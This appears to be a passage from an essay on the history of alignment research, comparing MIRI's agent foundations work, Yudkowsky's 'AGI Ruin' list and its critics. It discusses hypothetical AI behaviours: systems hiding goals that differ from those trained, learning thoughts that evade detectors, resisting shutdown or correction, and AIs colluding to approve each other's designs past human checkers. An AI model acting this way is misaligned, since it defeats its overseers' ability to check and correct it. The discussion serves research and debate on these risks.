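A plan published in 2025 on Anthropic's alignment research blog rejects the premise of MIRI's case most directly, at least for the first AGI systems. It argues that existing methods, including human feedback, can probably align such systems adequately under ideal circumstances, and that developers can succeed in practice without deep breakthroughs or a full understanding of what they are doing. But it also says that ordinary attempts could still plausibly produce a misaligned system, and that people are unlikely to soon understand the risk well enough to predict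 reliably when this will happen.

The plan therefore accepts much of what Soares and Fallenstein said about the state of knowledge. They thought that people should not trust a system without a theoretical account of why it deserves trust, and MIRI saw developing that theory as the only way to achieve alignment. Anthropic's plan assumes that the theory cannot arrive in time and looks for a way to manage without it. If the plan is right about the timing, more work on theory would not help much with the first AGI systems, however useful the finished theory would be. The plan does not claim that developers could also manage without the theory for far more capable systems.

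*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) looks further ahead, to superintelligence. It judges AI safety, measured in person-years of effort, to be harder than the development of steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It argues that several earlier concerns do not apply to language models, and guesses that the work is 10–20% done. Taken literally, that means the remaining work is four to nine times what has been done so far. The writer does not expect it to be finished in time at the present rate, and is not comfortable with letting AGI align itself unsupervised. So a person can think that language models have made alignment easier and still expect it to fail for lack of time.

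Supporters of agent foundations no longer tie it to building AI from scratch. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that both MIRI and Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for designing a new kind of AGI. He thinks they therefore overlooked the possibility that developers might build AGI out of neural networks without understanding intelligence, and then use an understanding of intelligence to align it. This possibility is now his main reason for enthusiasm about agent foundations. It also means the theory has to meet a higher standard, because it must apply to networks that nobody designed with it in mind. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had promised a theory of that kind.

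An early contributor to the field, whose work supplied the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, disagreed with Ngo. This contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems people are developing now, and called the subject "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Another sceptic thought intelligence too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands always looks messy. This is a fair warning against giving up too soon, but subjects that really are messy look messy too, so it cannot show that intelligence is simpler than it looks.

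The best evidence that the theoretical work taught people something is that its critics now use its concepts. Researchers who train and test neural networks worry about systems that acquire and hide goals different from the ones their training rewarded. Christiano's second way for supervision to fail is an example. Ngo thinks the idea was so important that it is now hard to see how new it was, and another participant in the discussion of his history traced such concepts mainly to theoretical alignment research. MIRI's researchers worked on a version of the problem, which they called subsystem alignment. But researchers can state the idea, and look for such goals in a trained network, without using logical induction or functional decision theory.

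## What the 2022 list asks for, and why the older problems are missing

Yudkowsky's own account of the dangers does not use logical induction either. *AGI Ruin* has 43 numbered items, preceded by three preliminary points numbered −3 to −1. Yudkowsky argues in items 1 to 9 that people must align very powerful systems correctly on the first try that matters. Items 10 to 36 are technical, and items 37 to 43 criticise the field. He calls the list a poorly organised collection of rants, written after he had failed several times to produce a well-organised one. A missing topic is therefore weaker evidence about his views than it would be in a research agenda.

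### What item −2 asks for

Item −2 explains what Yudkowsky means when he calls alignment "lethally difficult". He is not asking for any of the following:

- "ideal or perfect goals of 'provable' alignment";
- "total alignment of superintelligences on exact human values";
- satisfactory arguments from an AI about moral dilemmas that divide fairly reasonable people;
- "absolute certainty of an AI not killing everyone".

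"Philosophical perfection" would be too broad a paraphrase of these. Yudkowsky excludes settling disputed moral dilemmas, but he does not say whether an AI's builders need to have solved other philosophical problems, such as what "if the agent did a" means.

He then describes what he would accept. Let N be the number of people alive and D the number an AI kills while it carries out a pivotal act. Item −2 contains three standards:

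- **Any survivors.** P(D < N) is significantly above zero. Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".
- **A billion deaths.** P(D > 1 billion) is below 50%. He would "take" a system that met this standard.
- **Under 5%.** He thinks people who had made extinction less than roughly certain could probably get the chance below 5% with slightly more effort.

The billion-death standard would allow a system with a 49% chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people in 2022, or one that was certain to kill 900 million.

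Yudkowsky puts nearly all the difficulty in reaching the first standard, but he gives no argument in item −2 that the rest is easy. It would be easy if alignment depended on a few ideas that either work or fail, as Beth also assumes when she gives odds in the rocket dialogue. If methods improve gradually, raising a small chance of survival to a large one could take a lot of work.

In item −2, Yudkowsky also demands understanding. He does not care which method people use, but he wants "justifiable cause to believe" that a pivotally useful AGI will not kill everyone. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of justified confidence in 2014. Item −2 is not entirely consistent about this, since Yudkowsky would count any survivors as success, and people might survive by luck.

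MIRI later published an edited version of the list. It keeps the whole passage except the number, and its sixth item uses the term "pivotal use" for the pivotal act.

### How a low bar can still demand understanding

The standard is low in how many people have to survive, but the system must also be powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, and uses it to slightly overestimate how powerful such a system would need to be. He points out that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He also argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be harmless, and that people could not fully check an AI's plan for one. The builders would therefore have to rely on what they knew about the system itself.

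This can require a lot of knowledge even when the standard for survival is low. Suppose a system is safe only if its builders get 20 separate things right, and each has an independent probability p of going right. Their chance of getting all 20 right is p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each thing right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 96.6% | 50% |
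| 99.7% | 94% |

Builders who accept a 50% chance of success instead of 94% can fail about eleven times as often at each task, but they still have to get each one right 96.6% of the time. The example assumes they cannot find and correct mistakes before it is too late, which many of Yudkowsky's critics dispute.

MIRI had already combined a modest target with a high standard of understanding in a plan that Bensinger quoted again in 2022. The plan starts from a good long-run future and works backwards, looking at each step for the likeliest way to get there:

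1. People need a stable period in which to work out what a good future would be.
2. To get one, they first have to end the period in which somebody could cause a catastrophe with AGI.
3. The likeliest way to do that is to develop some protective technology with the help of AI systems that carry out a limited set of tasks.
4. These systems should have no more capability than the job requires.
5. A trustworthy project has to build them, with a lead over its rivals and a strong understanding of how its system solves problems.
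6. For such understanding to be possible, leading developers have to steer towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

MIRI directed its research at the last step. It examined "holes and anomalies" in what people know about real-world reasoning and decision-making, to become less confused about which approaches to AI would be suitable. Under the plan, developers must be able to account for all the AGI-level computation in their system, much as security engineers can explain why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. Developers may make only changes that preserve this ability.

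This is better evidence that MIRI saw the research as a prerequisite than a general statement that theory is important would be, because a later step in the plan depends on what the research was supposed to produce. But it was supposed to produce an understanding of which systems can be aligned, and logical uncertainty and decision theory were ways of looking for that understanding. MIRI also presented the plan as the most likely route to success, not the only one.

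Item −2 therefore does not contradict MIRI's 2018 case. MIRI was already aiming at limited tasks then and did not ask for certainty. Bensinger later thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name for the research. MIRI wanted to understand the components of agency, such as planning and self-modelling, but did not want the first AGI systems to be agents in every sense.

### The technical items, sorted

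The 27 technical items fall roughly into four groups, although several could go in more than one.

| What goes wrong, or what the argument uses | Items |
|---|---|
| Training produces the wrong goals, or good behaviour in training does not carry over to dangerous conditions | 10–16, 18, 20, 21, 32 |
| People cannot see what a system is thinking or check what it proposes | 17, 25–31, 33 |
| The argument uses an idea from agent foundations | 19, 22–24, 34, 35 |
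| People cannot safely confine a much more intelligent system | 36 |

The central problem with training is that developers cannot let a system kill people and then correct it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns still holds when it is more capable and has more options. According to item 20, human raters also make regular, predictable errors. Suppose they badly overrate one plan in every thousand. A system that picks plans at random will rarely pick that one, but one that searches all thousand for the highest rating will pick it every time.

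Yudkowsky argues that inspecting a system's thoughts would be of limited help. If developers learned that a medium-strength system was planning to kill them, they could refuse to run it, but they still would not know how to build a strong system that had no such plan. If they trained the system until their detector stopped finding bad thoughts, they would partly be training it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

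Item 19 is the clearest example of an HRAD problem that remains on the list. Nobody knows how to use training to give a system a goal about particular things in the world, as opposed to a goal about its sensor readings or rewards. The 2014 agenda discussed this under realistic world-models. Item 23 comes from another part of that agenda, error tolerance. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried to solve the shutdown problem and failed. In item 24 he compares training an agent to accept correction with teaching a system arithmetic and then teaching it, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems and fail on new ones, because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned.

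The remaining items in this group use ideas from agent foundations as premises about what AI will be like. In item 22, Yudkowsky claims that general intelligence has a relatively simple core. HRAD researchers had hoped to find such a core themselves. In 2022 Yudkowsky expects training to find it whether or not anyone understands it, and he thinks alignment has no equally simple core.

His use of decision theory also changed. MIRI had worried that an AI might keep a faulty decision rule. In items 34 and 35, the danger is that several AIs will reason about one another very well. Suppose an AI that wants staples designs a nanosystem, and an AI that wants paperclips checks the design for human operators. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approved its design. If the checker could verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it would approve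 the design. People could not join the deal because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Logical uncertainty does not appear even as a premise. The most likely reason is in item 21, where Yudkowsky contrasts beliefs with goals. A system that revises its beliefs badly makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the fault, whereas a system with a faulty goal can pass every test in training and diverge from the intended goal only afterwards. A system that misjudged how likely unproved mathematical claims are to be true would also make wrong predictions, so by this argument training would tend to fix it. Yudkowsky himself does not apply the argument to logical uncertainty. The argument fits decision theory less well, because he said in 2018 that self-improving agents can settle on different decision rules, and in item 21 he says much the same about goals.

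### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

In 2016, MIRI already had an agenda much closer to the 2022 list. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to align systems that resemble present machine learning but are far more capable. Most of their eight topics have a counterpart in the 2022 list.

| Topic in 2016 | The question | Nearest items in 2022 |
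|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data do not settle a case, and ask? | 10, 12 |
| Robust human imitation | How can a system imitate people who are doing complex tasks? | 32 |
| Informed oversight | How can a system help an overseer judge its actions? | 20, 28–31 |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system's goals concern the world and not its senses? | 18, 19 |
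| Conservative concepts | How can a system learn concepts that leave out strange edge cases? | no close match |
| Impact measures | How can a system reach its goal with few side effects? | no close match |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has done well enough? | no close match |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can a system lack reasons to deceive people or compete with them for resources? | 23, 24, 31 |

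Taylor and colleagues illustrate the first topic with a well-known parable. The US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has only learned to recognise brightness, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better learner would keep both hypotheses and ask someone to label a picture of an American tank in the sun, which would rule out brightness. But if the Soviets knew about the system, they might disguise their tanks. The new pictures would then not resemble the training data, so most of the known guarantees for such learners would no longer apply. The same difficulty underlies items 10 and 12, where the system's own greater capability creates the new conditions.

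Taylor and colleagues describe HRAD as a separate research programme. They call the 2014 agenda valuable and expect alignment to need both theoretical and applied research. Logical uncertainty was already missing from the list of problems in aligning trained systems that Yudkowsky helped to write in 2016. That same year, MIRI published its main result on logical uncertainty and gave its own progress on the topic the highest possible rating. Its absence from the 2022 list is therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky had changed his mind about its value.

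Yudkowsky's standard for success does seem to have fallen. The 2016 agenda discusses guarantees such as "the system makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. One precedent is a kind of learner that must either answer accurately or say that it does not know, which it may do only a limited number of times. Taylor and colleagues consider a 95% guarantee insufficient, since it would allow about 50 errors in 1,000 decisions. They mostly apply these strict standards to simple problems, though, and one can demand a perfect solution to a simple problem in order to gain only a moderate chance of success in reality. Still, Yudkowsky writes in item −2 that "at this point" he no longer cares how a solution works, which suggests that he once did.

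### Objections to the bar

Some of the list's critics think it asks too much, despite item −2. One of them, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, had written a private list of disagreements and found that it largely matched the one Christiano published. Both thought Yudkowsky, by emphasising the first critical try, understates how much people can learn from earlier, non-critical ones. For example, AI systems may behave deceptively before they can deceive anyone competently.

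In the invented example, builders need a 96.6% chance of getting each of 20 things right. If they have two independent tries at each, they need only about an 82% chance on a single try, and with three tries about 68%. A much poorer understanding would then be enough, provided that failures are visible and don't kill anyone.

Yudkowsky had addressed this in item 13. He argues that early tries help if people correctly foresee later problems, produce them early in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones. He also roughly estimates that if a system's deliberate efforts to look aligned emerge at a typical time for an alignment problem, about half of all alignment problems will first appear after them. This estimate assumes ignorance about when each problem appears, so evidence about real systems should replace it where such evidence exists. His point that solutions must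 still work in stronger systems is harder to answer with tests on weak ones.

Critics also doubt that people need a pivotal act at all. Readers of the list on the Effective Altruism Forum described a more gradual course, in which no project gets far ahead and smaller disasters give warning of larger ones. People would then have to keep aligned projects in the lead and catch failures early, but no single system would need the power to destroy every GPU. They would need less confidence in any one system, though they would have to keep succeeding with a long series of them. Yudkowsky replies in items 4 and 5 that he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so caution by the leader only postpones the problem.

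The graduate student also objected that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that alignment is hard with the claim that people cannot solve it in time. Yudkowsky does separate them in item −1, where he writes that nothing on the list is impossible in principle and that people could probably solve all of it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he does not estimate how long each problem would take, so the list supports the claim that the problems are hard better than the claim that time is too short.

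The student also objected that many of Yudkowsky's arguments assume an AI that plans explicitly with an exotic decision theory, and thought the first superintelligent systems were unlikely to take that form. The student was about to teach a course at Harvard on MIRI's kind of decision theory because it seemed fun, but did not expect the subject to help with alignment. Item 35 partly answers the objection with a version of the staples example that doesn't involve such a theory. In this version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its nanosystem, and the checker can see that the new superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

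### Whether the older problems were ever dangers

The simplest explanation for the omission is that these problems did not belong on a list of dangers. Soares and Bensinger had both said that MIRI's reason for studying them was not that it expected AI systems to fail at them, and the 2016 agenda and item 21 fit this.

Yudkowsky gave a further purpose in a later exchange with Kosoy. She had complained that MIRI was enthusiastic about logic and causal networks but mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data. He disagreed, replying that MIRI had looked "under some street lights where the light was better" because he didn't think other people's blundering in the dark helped much. MIRI had also wanted to train researchers in areas where strict formal criteria show when an answer is wrong. A problem can serve this purpose even if no AI will ever face it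 and no one will ever use the solution.

Kosoy asked why MIRI had not moved on once the exercise had served its purpose. She thought the street light had been useful for defining problems such as Vingean reflection, but that the solutions lay elsewhere. She was also less pessimistic about theory. Game theory, information theory and the theory of computation all began with vague concepts and little data, and she saw a theory of rational agents as a continuation of that work.

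The older problems are also missing from the part of the list where Yudkowsky describes what people lack. In item −1 he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work reliably. He thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. For decades, most of them used the sigmoid function,

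σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x),

whose slope is never more than 1/4. During training, the signal that tells early layers how to change is multiplied by this slope at every layer it passes through. After ten layers the slopes alone have reduced it to less than a millionth of its size, since (1/4)¹⁰ is about 0.00000095. The replacement, called ReLU, is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for every positive x, so it does not weaken the signal there.

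The example is practical knowledge about networks, not a result about ideal reasoning. Yudkowsky meant it only as a metaphor, but it shows that one can believe people lack crucial ideas without believing that agent foundations would supply them. Item 43 does suggest that he still valued theorists. In it he imagines a world that survives, where half the people who would have gone into string theory worked on alignment instead and made real progress. He does not say which problems they worked on.

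### Whether a smaller target made them unnecessary

MIRI might also have stopped needing solutions to the older problems when it chose an easier goal. In 2018, for instance, Yudkowsky accepted that causal decision theory might be enough for a limited system.

The dates do not fit this explanation well. According to a comment on *What just happened?*, by 2016 MIRI was giving up on an AI that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes and turning to task-directed AGI for a pivotal act. The commenter also describes solving agent foundations as the first step of MIRI's plan. So the smaller target coexisted with the older problems.

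They still did in 2018. Garrabrant, who had taken over the annual forecasts from Soares, predicted progress in five areas on MIRI's 1-to-5 scale.

| Area | Predicted progress in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Embedded world-models, including logical uncertainty | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 |
| Robust delegation, including trust in successors and correction by people | 2 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 |
| Other, including most results on the 2016 agenda | 2 |

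MIRI said the numbers should roughly show how it would divide its researchers' attention. The forecasts leave out work it did not expect to publish soon, which by then was a large part of its research. Even so, the topics of the machine-learning agenda had no category, while decision theory and the problems around logical uncertainty had the highest scores. If the smaller target had made the older problems unnecessary, one would expect them to score low and the machine-learning topics to score high.

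A smaller target also may not need less theory, and Kosoy thought it might need more. She argued that the goal of a given agent is a natural concept that probably has a fairly short mathematical definition. Putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects sounds simpler, but she thought that what counts as an undesirable side effect is very complex. Yudkowsky answered that people do not have a known goal that a system could simply copy. Builders would have to infer from safe training data what people would want in situations far outside those data, which he considered much harder than training a system to accept correction.

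Bensinger granted that Kosoy might be right about which target is harder in principle. But he did not think anyone could get a system to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI, and he thought somebody else might destroy the world if it took longer. He therefore preferred the smaller target because time would be short, which does not imply that people can reach it without the theory. Yudkowsky thinks both targets are out of reach for now, though the smaller one less so (item 24).

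### What failed, and what ran out of time

When MIRI's leaders later said that their research had failed, they did not always mean agent foundations. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI prioritized agent foundations from 2013 until 2017, when it turned to a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects.

The newer projects, which sought an alternative to gradient descent, were the ones that "largely failed", as Soares put it in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). He did not know whether they failed because MIRI carried them out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky gave up partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left.

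Bensinger confirmed afterwards that MIRI was cutting back these projects and not its work on agent foundations. MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020. Cartesian frames, by Garrabrant, is a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses a reasoner can consider. MIRI explained its interest by saying that research progress is often "bottlenecked" because people think about a problem in the wrong terms or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. On this account, the binding constraint is often a lack of good concepts, which might come from new theories as well as from solutions to the problems of 2014.

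By 2022 the discouragement extended to everything MIRI had tried. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough for them to pursue themselves. He added that they thought the work was producing some results, but too slowly for MIRI's current or past research to be on the critical path to human survival, and that they did not know what was on that path. Bensinger warned that neither man had checked his summary. If it is accurate, MIRI's leaders were not claiming in 2022 that agent foundations was the binding constraint.

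The later statements mostly repeat the point about time. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers about when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. The strategy update that reported the poll put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. It had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as a separate group. MIRI probably still thought the work was relevant, since it praised the team for "a true attempt to tackle one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces today".

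When MIRI (2024) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would let this team go. A pause is valuable because of what people do with the extra time, and agent foundations seemed an obvious use of it. The objection is good if lack of time was the only obstacle, because a long enough pause would remove that obstacle.

The strategy update suggests that Soares and Yudkowsky saw another obstacle. Both believed that humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, the scarcest input is researchers' ability. The reader had anticipated this too, and thought those smarter people would still benefit from as much earlier work as possible. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with its new priorities. One dissenter wanted to keep a substantial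 focus on research, and to use MIRI's experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

The shorter retrospectives are less exact. MIRI (2025) told potential donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. According to the fuller history in the strategy update, however, MIRI spent its first years trying to speed up AI, and the years from about 2006 to 2012 mainly building communities concerned with reasoning and catastrophic risk.

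In the 2026 discussion of *What just happened?*, the commenter who described agent foundations as the plan's first step defended the plan because it "failed gracefully". MIRI had started by trying to understand agency instead of spending a lot of money and computing power on systems it did not understand. If it had succeeded, the commenter thought, it would also have been much less confused about strategy and could have reconsidered its later steps. That would make the theory valuable even if no AI system ever used it. It also means MIRI's later steps were provisional, so nobody can tell from its plan exactly which results an aligned AI would have needed.
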